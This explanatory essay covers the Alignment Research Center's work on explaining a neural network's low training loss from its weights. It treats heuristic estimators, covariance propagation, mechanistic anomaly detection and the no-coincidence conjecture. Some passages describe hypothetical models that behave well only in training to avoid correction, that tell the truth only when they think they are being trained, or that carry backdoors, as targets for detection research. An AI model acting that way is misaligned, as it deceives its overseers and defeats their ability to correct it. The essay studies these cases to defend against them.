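# Explaining a neural network's low training loss by its internal structure

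## The gap between a trained network's loss and a random network's

A trained neural network predicts its training data far better than the same network with random weights. Explaining this gap by the network's internal structure means finding what about the trained weights produces the good predictions. The explanation has to be complete enough that an algorithm could deduce the network's success from the weights and the explanation, without running the network on the data. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that wants future AI systems to act in line with human interests, has worked on this problem since 2022. Nobody can yet explain a large language model this way. There are partial results for much smaller and simpler networks, and researchers disagree about how far those results will extend.

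### Weights, activations and loss

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of numbers, the *weights*, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing every negative number with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are the network's *activations*, which change with every input while the weights stay fixed. In a language model, the input is text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next.

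Before training starts, a random number generator sets the weights. A network in this state is a *random network*, and its predictions are worthless. Training then runs the network on real text, scores its predictions, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. A training run repeats this procedure, called *gradient descent*, many times.

The network's score is its *loss*. If the network gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, measured in *nats*. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 6.9 when p is one in a thousand. The *training loss* is the average loss per token over the training data.

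### How big the gap is

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Assigning every token the same probability, about 0.00002, gives a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats, on each prediction. Random networks have a loss close to this. *Notes on Implementing GPT-2 from scratch*, one person's log of training such a model, reports a loss of 11.03 before the first update. This is slightly higher than the loss from equal probabilities, as expected, because a random network's probabilities are a bit uneven, and unevenness unrelated to the text raises the loss slightly on average.

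A trained network might have a loss of 3 nats per token, which is about what the smallest GPT-2 gets on web text, though the figure varies with the model, the vocabulary and the text. Since e^−3 is about 0.05, such a network typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.05, some 2,500 times what a uniform guess over the vocabulary gives it. These ratios multiply across tokens, so over a passage of a hundred tokens, the trained network gives the true text a probability about 10^340 times higher.

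The same average loss can come from very different predictions on individual tokens. A network could reach an average of 3 nats by giving the right token a probability of 0.5 on half of the tokens and only 0.005 on the rest. It could also achieve some of the drop from 10.8 nats without using context, just by giving common tokens more probability than rare ones. A full explanation of the gap has to cover this simple part as well as the part that requires more sophisticated predictions.

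ARC's usual example is the much larger GPT-4, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no training loss, and it withholds the model's size, its training compute and the make-up of its data. The report does plot the model's final loss on code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which was not in the training set. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*, a forum post, estimates from that plot a loss of about 1.2 bits per word, which is about 0.83 nats at 0.69 nats per bit. (The post gives 1.73, apparently from dividing by 0.69 instead of multiplying.) This figure is not directly comparable to the 3 nats above, because the text is different and a "word" in the plot may not be a GPT-2 token.

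The same plot shows OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on this code, which was made shortly after the training run began and proved accurate. OpenAI trained smaller models with far less compute, fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses, where C is the training compute and a, b and c are constants, and read off the value at GPT-4's compute. This resembles what ARC is after in that it didn't require running the finished network, but it didn't use the network's weights either. If someone had scrambled those weights after training, the curve would still have given the same number, which would have been badly wrong for the scrambled network.

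*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives a figure related to the chance that random weights would reach a trained network's loss by luck. It estimates that randomly generated weights have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of nearly matching the predictions of the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. A near match here means a KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are) of at most 0.01 nats.

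Matching the trained model's predictions is a much stricter condition than matching its loss, since many other networks might do equally well while predicting differently. The chance of equal loss must therefore be higher than the chance of equal predictions. Any error in the estimation method would also make the estimate too low. But the estimate is so small that multiplying it by a number with a million zeros would make little difference, so luck is not a serious explanation for finding a network in this region.

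### Three different questions

The question "Why does a trained network have such a low loss?" can mean at least three things, and people who study one of them often seem to be answering another.

Someone who asks why a trained network's loss is so much lower than a random network's may want to know why gradient descent finds weights with low loss. There is no general guarantee that small steps that reduce the loss will lead to such weights, but in practice they do. This is a question about the training process, and it has a large literature. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that this literature is converging on "learning mechanics", a physics-like theory of how a network's weights and loss change as it learns. A common answer at present is that having so many weights makes the loss easy to reduce. Simon and colleagues think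 this is roughly right, but say that how it happens in real networks still needs to be specified. They also want a theory that describes coarse totals and averages and deliberately leaves out detail.

A second question is why low loss on the training data carries over to new data, since a network with enough weights could memorise its training set. One influential approach, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory*, concerns the volume of the region of weight space where the loss is within a small margin ε of the best achievable. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*.

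For example, if a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the weights with loss below 0.0001 run from −0.01 to 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide, and λ is 1/4. In simple cases with many weights, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory's predictions that learning favours solutions with a low λ and that these solutions generalise better. It also notes that the predictions apply straightforwardly only at the global minimum of the loss and in the limit of infinite data, conditions that real training runs fall well short of.

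Scherlis and Belrose defend a related but looser idea, the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that simple functions take up more of the weight space than complicated ones, and that the chance of gradient descent ending in a given low-loss region is roughly proportional to the region's size. Consistent with this, they found that networks that had overfitted their training data sat in smaller regions than networks that generalised well. They think the strongest version, in which training samples exactly as ideal Bayesian inference would, is probably false.

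The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes a network's finished weights as given and asks what about them makes the loss low. Eric Neyman wrote in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (February 2025) that GPT-4 has a really surprising property, a training loss far lower than a random network's, and that ARC wants to understand the "structural properties of the neural net that result in it getting low loss".

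The memorising network shows the difference between explaining generalisation and explaining low training loss. Its low loss doesn't carry over to new data, but its weights can still explain why the training loss is low, because they must somehow store the memorised text and the network must somehow look it up. ARC would want that mechanism spelled out just as it would for a network that had learned grammar. The learning coefficient wouldn't supply it, since in the simple cases it counts the weights that matter without describing what they do.

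*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a paper from ARC, suggests picturing the trained weights as the sum of a random part and a structured part that training has selected because it lowers the loss. The explanation would then be a description of the structured part. The paper leaves this idea for later research to develop.

### Three answers that are too easy

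Training causes a network's low loss, but knowing that a network was trained doesn't explain how its weights produce that loss. The same weights would have the same loss whether they came from gradient descent or an extremely lucky random draw, so something about the weights themselves must make the loss low. Similarly, natural selection explains why animals have hearts, but to learn how a heart moves blood one has to look at its chambers and valves.

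Running the network on its training data measures the loss precisely but doesn't explain it. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 statement of ARC's plans by its executive director, makes this point with a newer model, GPT-5.6. The model will correctly answer a high proportion of mathematics problems generated at random from a simple recipe, but nobody can calculate its success rate by analysing how it works. The only way to find the rate is to run the model.

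For ARC this is a practical worry as well as an intellectual one. A measurement covers only the inputs someone tested. A model that told the truth only when it believed it was in training would pass every check on the training data. According to *Returning to ARC*, someone who understood mechanistically why the model's answers were good on that data could predict where they would stop being good.

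A list of a trained network's weights doesn't explain its low loss. The weights and the data together determine the loss exactly, but computing it from them means running the network, which measures the loss rather than explaining it. A random network of the same design also has a complete list of weights, of the same length, and neither list shows what the trained network has that the random one lacks.

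### What would count

ARC therefore wants a description of *structure*, meaning regularities in the weights or activations that affect the outputs and that a random network would not have. ARC writes this description, or *explanation*, as π and sometimes calls it "advice", because it is meant as a hint for an algorithm. The algorithm uses the weights and the hint to work out that the loss should be low.

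The explanation has to cover the whole network. Researchers have identified many individual mechanisms inside language models. Finding one is progress, but it explains only part of the gap. Neyman concludes that someone studying one part of a network can rely on convenient assumptions, such as that each concept the network uses corresponds to a direction in its activation space, but an explanation of the entire loss must also account for the parts of the network where such assumptions fail.

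An algorithm also has to be able to use the explanation, but people don't need to be able to read it. This separates ARC from most of *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to describe how networks work in terms people can follow. ARC's reason is that the structures that matter most for safety might not be ones humans can understand, and Neyman does not think it is safe to assume otherwise. The explanations are meant as inputs to formally specified tasks, such as noticing when a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason, or estimating the probability of a rare and terrible output that has never appeared in testing. According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, much as developers find the networks themselves, so a successful one might well be another enormous table of numbers.

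Neyman reports that some of the researchers ARC has talked to doubt that every trained network has an explanation this complete, and their doubt is reasonable. ARC's confidence comes from a more general belief, which it takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

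## 2022: Predicting what a computation does without running it

Checking whether every trained network has an explanation requires a definition of "explanation" that an algorithm could use. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) was ARC's first attempt at one, though it barely discusses neural networks until its last appendix. When mathematicians and physicists don't know how two things are related, they often provisionally treat them as unrelated and see what follows. The paper starts from this habit.

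### Twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but we can easily make a reasonable guess at how many there are below a large number N.

A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, and so is the number two places above it. The chance that both are prime depends on how the two events are related, which is extremely hard to calculate. Under the *presumption of independence*, if we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but don't know how they are related, we multiply the two, and revise the result if we later find a relation. This gives a probability of about 1/ln²N for each pair, or about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N. Since that number grows without limit, we would expect infinitely many twin primes.

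The estimate then needs correcting. If x is a prime above 2, x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, but if x is a prime above 3, x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. After smaller corrections for 5, 7 and so on, the estimate is about 30% above N/ln²N.

Sometimes a correction shows that an estimate was completely wrong. The only neighbouring numbers, x and x + 1, that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. Without this correction, the earlier reasoning also predicts N/ln²N such pairs and gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many.

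Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two ways an estimate can be off. The first is chance. The rule predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be very surprising (there are four). The second is that someone may point out a relation nobody had considered. The rule's probabilities cover only chance, which is how it could assign a probability of 1 to a false statement.

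### What a heuristic estimator does

The paper's goal is a *heuristic estimator*, its term for a program that can carry out this kind of reasoning. The program takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it (π₁, π₂ and so on), and returns one number, the best estimate of the quantity given those arguments.

The closest existing thing to a heuristic estimator is a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "undecided". A heuristic estimator has to return a number every time, even when it is given no arguments. It takes a set of arguments because no single one is conclusive, and one may raise the estimate while another lowers it. Like a proof checker, it doesn't come up with the arguments itself, so its estimates are only as good as the arguments it receives.

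Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give the example of estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no information about particular digits, an estimator should treat each one as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The average is 4.5, so it should return 20 × 4.5 = 90. If it then receives a proof that the first digit is 5, it should return 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second digit is 4 brings the estimate back to 90. Once it has proofs for all twenty digits, it returns the true sum, 78.

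The first proof in this example was correct, but it moved the estimate slightly further from the truth. The 2022 paper acknowledges that this will happen with any estimator.

A proof of the answer would be much stronger than a heuristic argument, but much harder to find, because it has to rule out every relation that could change the answer. Suppose fifteen frictionless pool balls start on the left half of a table and move off in random directions at one metre per second. A heuristic argument that treats the balls as independent puts the chance that most of them are on the left half after twenty seconds at almost exactly one half. The same method works for 10²⁰ gas molecules, because it only tracks the probabilities for one typical particle. Christiano and colleagues point out that for large physical systems, a proof would have to show that life is unlikely to evolve, since a system containing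 life would make the estimate badly wrong.

The same difficulty arises with neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) discusses an image-recognition network in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. People who describe this connection assume that no third neuron cancels out the first. This assumption is reasonable until someone finds such a neuron, but a proof would have to show that none exists.

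Sampling is the more obvious alternative to a proof, and for many purposes it is better than a heuristic argument. If someone runs a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time, this is more convincing than any heuristic argument that it nearly always outputs 1, because a heuristic argument might have overlooked a relation. Christiano and colleagues agree, but they object that the samples don't show why the circuit outputs 1. Someone could rewrite the circuit so that nobody could follow its workings, and sampling would still give the same answer.

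Sampling also fails on very rare events. It takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². But if an output requires 256 unrelated bits to all be 0, multiplying 256 halves together gives the probability immediately.

The definition of a heuristic estimator doesn't exclude sampling, since a program that averaged a circuit's outputs on random inputs would count as one. But the paper aims for a *deductive* estimator, which works forward from the circuit's definition to its outputs. Suppose each kind of estimator is estimating the sum of a vast number of terms, and one term turns out to be 1 larger than expected. A deductive estimator adds 1 to its estimate. A sampling estimator treats the term as evidence about all the terms it hasn't examined, and may revise its estimate by far more. The paper acknowledges that it can't turn this distinction into a definition. Banning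 randomness would not solve this, because a program could choose its test inputs by a fixed but complicated rule and reveal just as little about why the circuit behaves as it does.

### Means and covariances in a small circuit

A circuit with two inputs can show how an estimator might work. Let x and y each be equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let a = x AND y, which is 1 when both inputs are 1, and b = x OR y, which is 1 when at least one input is 1. The task is to estimate how often a and b are both 1.

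*Mean propagation* goes through the circuit one gate at a time and stores only each gate's average value, which for a bit is its probability of being 1. The inputs each average 1/2. Since x and y are independent, a averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and b averages 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The method then treats a and b as independent too, and estimates the chance that both are 1 as 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

But whenever a is 1, both inputs are 1, so b is 1 too. The chance that a and b are both 1 is therefore the chance that a is 1, which is 1/4.

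*Covariance propagation* fixes this by also storing how pairs of quantities vary together. The *covariance* of a and b is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is zero if they are independent. Here it is 1/4 − 3/16 = 1/16. This calculation uses the true average of the product, 1/4, but an estimator has to compute the covariance from the gates without being given that average.

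It can do this by writing the gates as arithmetic. For bits, a = xy and b = x + y − xy, which is x + y − a. The covariance of a with a sum is the sum of its covariances with each part, so

Cov(a, b) = Cov(a, x) + Cov(a, y) − Var(a),

where Var(a), the *variance* of a, is its covariance with itself. For a product such as a = xy, the paper's rule for the covariance with any other quantity w is

Cov(xy, w) = Cov(x, w) × (average of y) + Cov(y, w) × (average of x).

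A fair bit has a variance of 1/4, and x and y have a covariance of 0. Substituting x for w gives Cov(a, x) = 1/4 × 1/2 + 0 = 1/8, and by symmetry Cov(a, y) is also 1/8. The variance of a is 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16, so Cov(a, b) = 1/8 + 1/8 − 3/16 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate of 3/16 gives the true answer, 1/4.

The paper states these rules for circuits whose inputs follow a bell curve, but they happen to be exact here as well. In general they are guesses, because the product rule ignores any relation that only appears among three quantities at once. For example, let z be 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. Any two of x, y and z are independent, so their covariances are all zero, and an estimator that uses only covariances gives a 1/8 chance that all three are 1. The true chance is 0. Tracking relations among three or more quantities as well corrects this error. The paper calls this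 method cumulant propagation, and ARC applied it to random networks in 2026.

A circuit with n gates has about n² covariances, far too many to track in a large network. The paper therefore uses a list of the pairs worth tracking as the argument π, and sets every other covariance to zero. ARC counts such a list as an explanation.

An incomplete list can make the estimate worse than having no list. Suppose the list for the circuit above contains the pair (a, b) and all the variances but leaves out (a, x) and (a, y). Then the estimated covariance of a and b is −3/16, and the estimated chance that both are 1 is 0. The true chance is 1/4, and with no list the algorithm would have returned 3/16, which is closer.

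### From circuits to training loss

A neural network is also a circuit, with billions of operations. Its training loss is the average of −ln p over random draws from the training data. In principle, then, an estimator that can handle large circuits can estimate a network's loss from its weights, and the estimate will depend on the arguments the estimator receives.

Suppose a language has only two tokens, which are equally common, and a network always gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, favouring each token half the time. Its loss is 0.105 nats when the favoured token comes next and 2.303 nats when the other one does. An estimator with no argument connecting the favoured token to the token that comes next treats the two as independent, so it estimates that the network is right half the time and returns the average of the two losses, 1.20 nats. This is worse than the 0.69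 nats for giving both tokens equal probability, because the network's predictions are confident and the estimator has no argument yet that they are accurate.

Adding an argument that the favoured token and the real one have a covariance of 0.225 lowers the estimate. With that covariance, the two agree 95% of the time, so the estimate falls to 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 2.303 = 0.22 nats.

Likewise, for a network with GPT-2's vocabulary, an estimator should predict a loss of roughly 10.8 nats if it has no argument connecting the network's outputs to the right answers. That is the chance level, and the estimate should be higher if the network is confident. If the observed loss is 3 nats, then on this view an explanation of the low loss is whatever lowers the estimate to 3. An argument that the network favours common words would lower it part of the way. That argument depends on a fact about English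 and a fact about the weights, and ARC expects an explanation to draw on both.

A network's low training loss can always be explained by running the network on every training example and giving the estimator the results. Christiano and colleagues accept exhaustive checks of this kind as explanations, but very bad ones, because each step just happens to work out and the whole is as surprising as what it was meant to explain. The definition therefore has to penalise long explanations in some way, as well as require them to bring the estimate down to the observed loss.

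### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Measuring a model's loss gives its value but doesn't explain why it is low. In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out a use that requires an explanation. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the people overseeing it can't check.) The idea is to explain a model's behaviour on its training data, then raise an alarm when the same behaviour occurs on a new input for a different reason.

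In the post's main example, several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model is very good at predicting what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will be safe, but the model predicts only the camera footage, and a thief might fool the cameras.

1. Collect training cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
2. Find an explanation π of why the model predicts a diamond on camera in these cases. This is a very specific thing to predict, with millions of pixels that have to agree across cameras and from one frame to the next. In words, π might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same. In practice it would describe how the model's activations represent this.
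3. Take a new case in which the model again predicts a diamond on camera. In this one, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video.
4. Check whether π accounts for the new prediction. It doesn't, because the arrangement of atoms changed. The picture stayed the same because the thief made the fake to look like the original. The method therefore flags the case.

Even a perfect copy would fail the check. Under π, atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, and replacing the whole diamond is a large disturbance.

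This method detects unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection detects unusual inputs. It can therefore flag an ordinary-looking input and pass an odd-looking one that the model handles in the normal way.

Real training data may contain unnoticed tampering, in which case a full explanation of the model's predictions will include tampering as one of the reasons. The post therefore sets a limit, ε, on how much of the behaviour bad reasons could account for. Suppose that in 90% of the training cases nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 9.99% a guard stopped the thief, and in 0.01% someone tampered with the cameras. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but are sure that bad ones account for less than 0.1% of the cases. The algorithm considers every set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the cases, and checks whether any of these sets fails to explain the new prediction.

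A set that leaves out tampering still covers 99.99% of the cases, so it counts. It can't explain a picture that comes from tampering, so the algorithm flags that picture. A set that leaves out the guard covers only 90.01%, so every set that counts must include the guard, and the algorithm doesn't flag a picture of a diamond that a guard has just saved.

In the same example, the algorithm would have wrongly flagged a successful defence as suspicious if guards had stopped thieves in only 0.05% of the training cases. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the model to find new ways to protect the diamond, because any new way would be an unusual reason for the diamond to be safe.

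The post suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is in place, that single fact explains both readings, whether a guard saved it or nobody came. A thief has to fool the camera and the plate separately. An algorithm could therefore look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet, and accept any case that passes through it. ARC mostly put this idea on hold until it had a better account of what explanations would look like.

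ARC hoped the method would also catch a model that behaves well during training only to avoid correction. Such a model's good answers in training and its harmful ones later would come from the same parts of the network, but for different reasons. As a first test, ARC proposed detecting *backdoors*. Someone trains a model to behave normally except on inputs with a secret feature, and the method has to recognise those inputs when they arrive. This test is easy to set up and score, even with tiny models. ARC had no working method when it published the proposal, and critics later raised problems beyond the missing definition of an explanation.

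### Whether explaining costs more than learning

The plan required the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to define explanations, find them, and check whether a particular output fits them. Late in 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified finding explanations as the main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to think it possible. Training a large model is already extremely expensive, and the method would be useless in practice if explaining the model cost far more.

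The post first suggests that an explanation might be no bigger than the model. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has 175 billion weights, so an explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" go together in its output might need at most 175 billion numbers. If developers found models by trying random weights, they could find an explanation of the same size in about the same time by trying random explanations. Training instead improves the weights in small steps, so the argument also requires that each small change to the model need only an equally small change to the explanation. The post describes this as plausible for gradient descent but doesn't show it.

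It then gives a counterexample to its own suggestion, in which the explanation could be much larger than the model. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a rule about their neighbours, and the rule takes perhaps 200 bits to write down. But explaining why two distant cells tend to switch on a fixed time apart might require describing a moving pattern of 250 cells.

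Finding it may still take little computation. One such moving pattern is the *glider*, a small shape that travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders can produce a noticeable correlation only if they often appear by chance when the model simulates a random grid. Someone who uses as much computation to look for patterns as the model uses for its simulation should therefore come across gliders too. This reasoning led to the post's revised conjecture that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. The post contains no proof and no clear counterexample.

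The glider argument is more convincing for average behaviour, such as training loss, than for rare failures, because a pattern that matters on average has to turn up fairly often. ARC also hoped to estimate the probability of catastrophes that almost never happen, and a search of this size might never find the pattern that causes one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued that there would be a deeper problem if no efficient method could tell a real diamond on camera from a faked one, even with unlimited correctly labeled examples. In a sense, the model itself wouldn't "know" which was which, so there would be no knowledge to elicit. ARC also had no strong argument that telling the two apart is always feasible.

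### What estimators still couldn't do

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- its estimate of a fixed number is that number;
- its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies the estimate by the same constant;
- if there is a proof that a quantity can't be negative, then some argument based on the proof keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments are present;
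- irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate;
- repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either;
- without a reason to think that two quantities are related, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, fails to respect proofs, and so does the simpler version that tracks only a chosen list of covariances. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and Y has a covariance of 0.9 with both X and Z. If the list leaves out the covariance between X and Z, the algorithm sets it to zero. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative.

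Replacing every negative estimate with zero would break the rule about sums and discard whatever the calculation had found. In this case, a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. But when the missing piece is a relation among many quantities, the paper's authors don't know how to fix the estimate without exponentially increasing the computing time.

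Choosing which arguments to include can also skew an estimate. In the square-root example, someone who supplied proofs only for the high digits could push the estimate well above 90, although each proof would be correct and the true sum is 78. Having a second person argue the other side doesn't always help. The paper describes an infinite sum with a finite total, whose terms gradually shrink. About a third of the terms are positive and the rest are negative, but a positive term is twice as large as a negative one would be at the same point. If two people take turns revealing the next term that favours their side, each positive term outweighs the negative one paired with it, and the estimate rises without limit. The authors hope that only badly behaved quantities cause this much trouble, and say that otherwise the whole project would be in doubt. The problem matters for training loss because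 ARC hopes to find explanations by optimisation, and a search that rewards low estimates of the loss could select arguments that make the loss look lower than it is.

ARC expected significant progress on defining explanations within six months of its late-2022 posts. Nearly two years later, its estimator was still hypothetical. The 2024 paper, from which the square-root example comes, added the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that an estimate is probably too low, it should already have raised that estimate.

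Christiano and colleagues put this in two ways. Under *iterated estimation*, an estimator's estimate of what it would return with more arguments should equal its current answer. Before it receives the proof about √101, for instance, its best guess at its answer after the proof should be 90. Under *error orthogonality*, the estimator should expect the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated with its estimates of other quantities from the same arguments or fewer. Otherwise it could improve the first estimate by adding some multiple of one of the others.

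It is hard to tell whether a given estimator has these properties. A program could pass the first test by treating questions about its own answers as a special case, without estimating anything else any better. The paper therefore tries an external test called *accuracy*, which requires that, over a known collection of problems, the estimator's errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictors.

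Accuracy was hard to achieve even in the narrow setting of estimating the average product of several related bell-curve variables, which is close to what covariance propagation does at each multiplication. The paper proves that computing the simplest kind of accurate estimator for this problem, a weighted sum of the predictors, is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody expects to find a fast algorithm. The authors conjecture that more complicated accurate estimators are also infeasible to compute. They found that approximately accurate estimates are feasible under certain assumptions about the predictors, but couldn't settle the general case.

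## 2023 to 2025: Must an improbable result have an explanation?

By 2023, ARC had a list of properties that a heuristic estimator should have, but no estimator that had them all. A more basic risk was that some networks might get a low loss for no reason that anyone could write down in a reasonable amount of space, in which case no estimator could deduce that loss. ARC believes that this doesn't happen, but it found this informal belief hard to argue about. In 2023 it therefore wrote down a related mathematical conjecture, which it published in February 2025.

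### Gowers's principle

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asks why mathematicians are confident about some statements that nobody has proved. One of his examples is that pi is *normal*, which means that in the long run each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Nobody can even rule out that all of pi's digits beyond some point are 0s and 1s.

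Gowers argues that pi is normal. If it weren't, he reasons, there would have to be a reason for the bias in its digits. This relies on his no-coincidence principle, that nothing so outrageous would be true in mathematics without a reason. But nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that showed up clearly within the first million digits, where there is no sign of one.

He admits that the second step is less convincing. The number e^(pi√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, and anyone who calculated only the first twelve decimal places would wrongly conclude that it was a whole number. It comes so close because it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are 640,320³ and 744, and whose other terms are all tiny.

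A reason in this sense doesn't have to be a proof. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. As we count upward, the primes with remainder 3 are almost always ahead, although one would expect the two types to take turns in the lead. Those with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861. Mathematicians call this tendency *Chebyshev's bias*, and they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is itself unproved. But they have a heuristic explanation. Roughly, the count that splits evenly between the two remainders includes the squares of primes as well as the primes. The squares of odd primes all have remainder 1, so more of the primes themselves must have remainder 3.

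The principle applies only to "outrageous" coincidences. Pi has six 9s in a row starting at its 762nd decimal place. The chance of this happening so early is less than one in a thousand, and Gowers calls it surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation. He counts an event as a miracle only if it is very unlikely and also has a very simple description, because any string of six digits is unlikely if one is allowed to name it afterwards. He also restricts the principle to "natural" statements. He suggests some criteria for naturalness, but doesn't claim to have a watertight definition of either a miracle or a simple description.

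### The conjecture

ARC's version avoids the question of naturalness by choosing one property in advance and asking about every circuit that has it. The circuits are *reversible*, meaning that each gate's inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. A reversible circuit on 3n bits therefore permutes the 2^(3n) possible inputs, sending no two to the same output.

A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. A circuit that flips every bit has this property, since it turns the n zeros into ones.

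The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is an algorithm V, the *verifier*, which receives a reversible circuit C and an explanation string π, runs in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

- for every circuit C that has property P, there is some π, of a length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
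- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The first condition covers every circuit with the property, whether someone designed it or found it by a long search. The second rules out a V that accepts everything.

ARC thinks the exact meaning of "random" probably doesn't matter much as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well. Its example is a circuit with n² layers of n gates each. Each gate has three inputs and three outputs, the wires go to the gates at random, and each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits.

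### How unlikely the property is

There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything. If the circuit were a completely random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a chance of 2^(−n) of producing an output that ends in n zeros. Treating the inputs as independent, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

This probability is so small that, even with so many possible circuits, chance shouldn't produce one with property P. For n = 20, e^(−2^20) is about 10^(−455,000). In ARC's example distribution, a circuit then has 400 layers of 20 gates, so there are 40,320^8,000, or about 10^36,800, ways to choose the gates, and at most (60!)^400, or about 10^32,800, ways to connect the wires. There are therefore at most about 10^70,000 circuits. If each had a 10^(−455,000) chance of having property P, the expected number with the property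 would be at most about 10^(−385,000).

For n = 10 the comparison is reversed. The chance is about 10^(−445), but there are up to 10^7,800 circuits, so a great many could have the property by luck. The crossover is at around n = 16. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows, and exceptions at small n don't refute it, because a verifier could include a list of them.

Some circuits have property P at n = 20, including one in ARC's distribution that flips every bit. That circuit alone has a probability of at least 10^(−70,000), so the true chance of P is far higher than 10^(−455,000). ARC attributes the discrepancy to modelling circuits as random shuffles. A circuit with property P must differ from a random shuffle in some way that matters, and ARC conjectures that a short π can always describe the difference.

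For typical circuits, the model has been proved accurate only for limited numbers of inputs. Gowers introduced random reversible circuits of this kind in 1996. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any k inputs fixed in advance, a random circuit on n wires sends them to outputs distributed almost exactly as under a random shuffle. With the wires in a line, this takes roughly n × k² layers. But ARC's estimate concerns 2^(2n) inputs at once, and no circuit of polynomial size can match a random shuffle that closely on so many. For larger numbers of inputs, there is only a conjecture that no efficient test can tell the circuits from random shuffles. In support, Gay and colleagues note that every known efficient attack already fails against circuits that look random on any four inputs.

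### Formulations that ARC discarded

ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the "coincidence" was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. This failed for two reasons. Deep random circuits of this kind mostly compute a constant, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising. A verifier could also run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if every output was 1, without needing an explanation.

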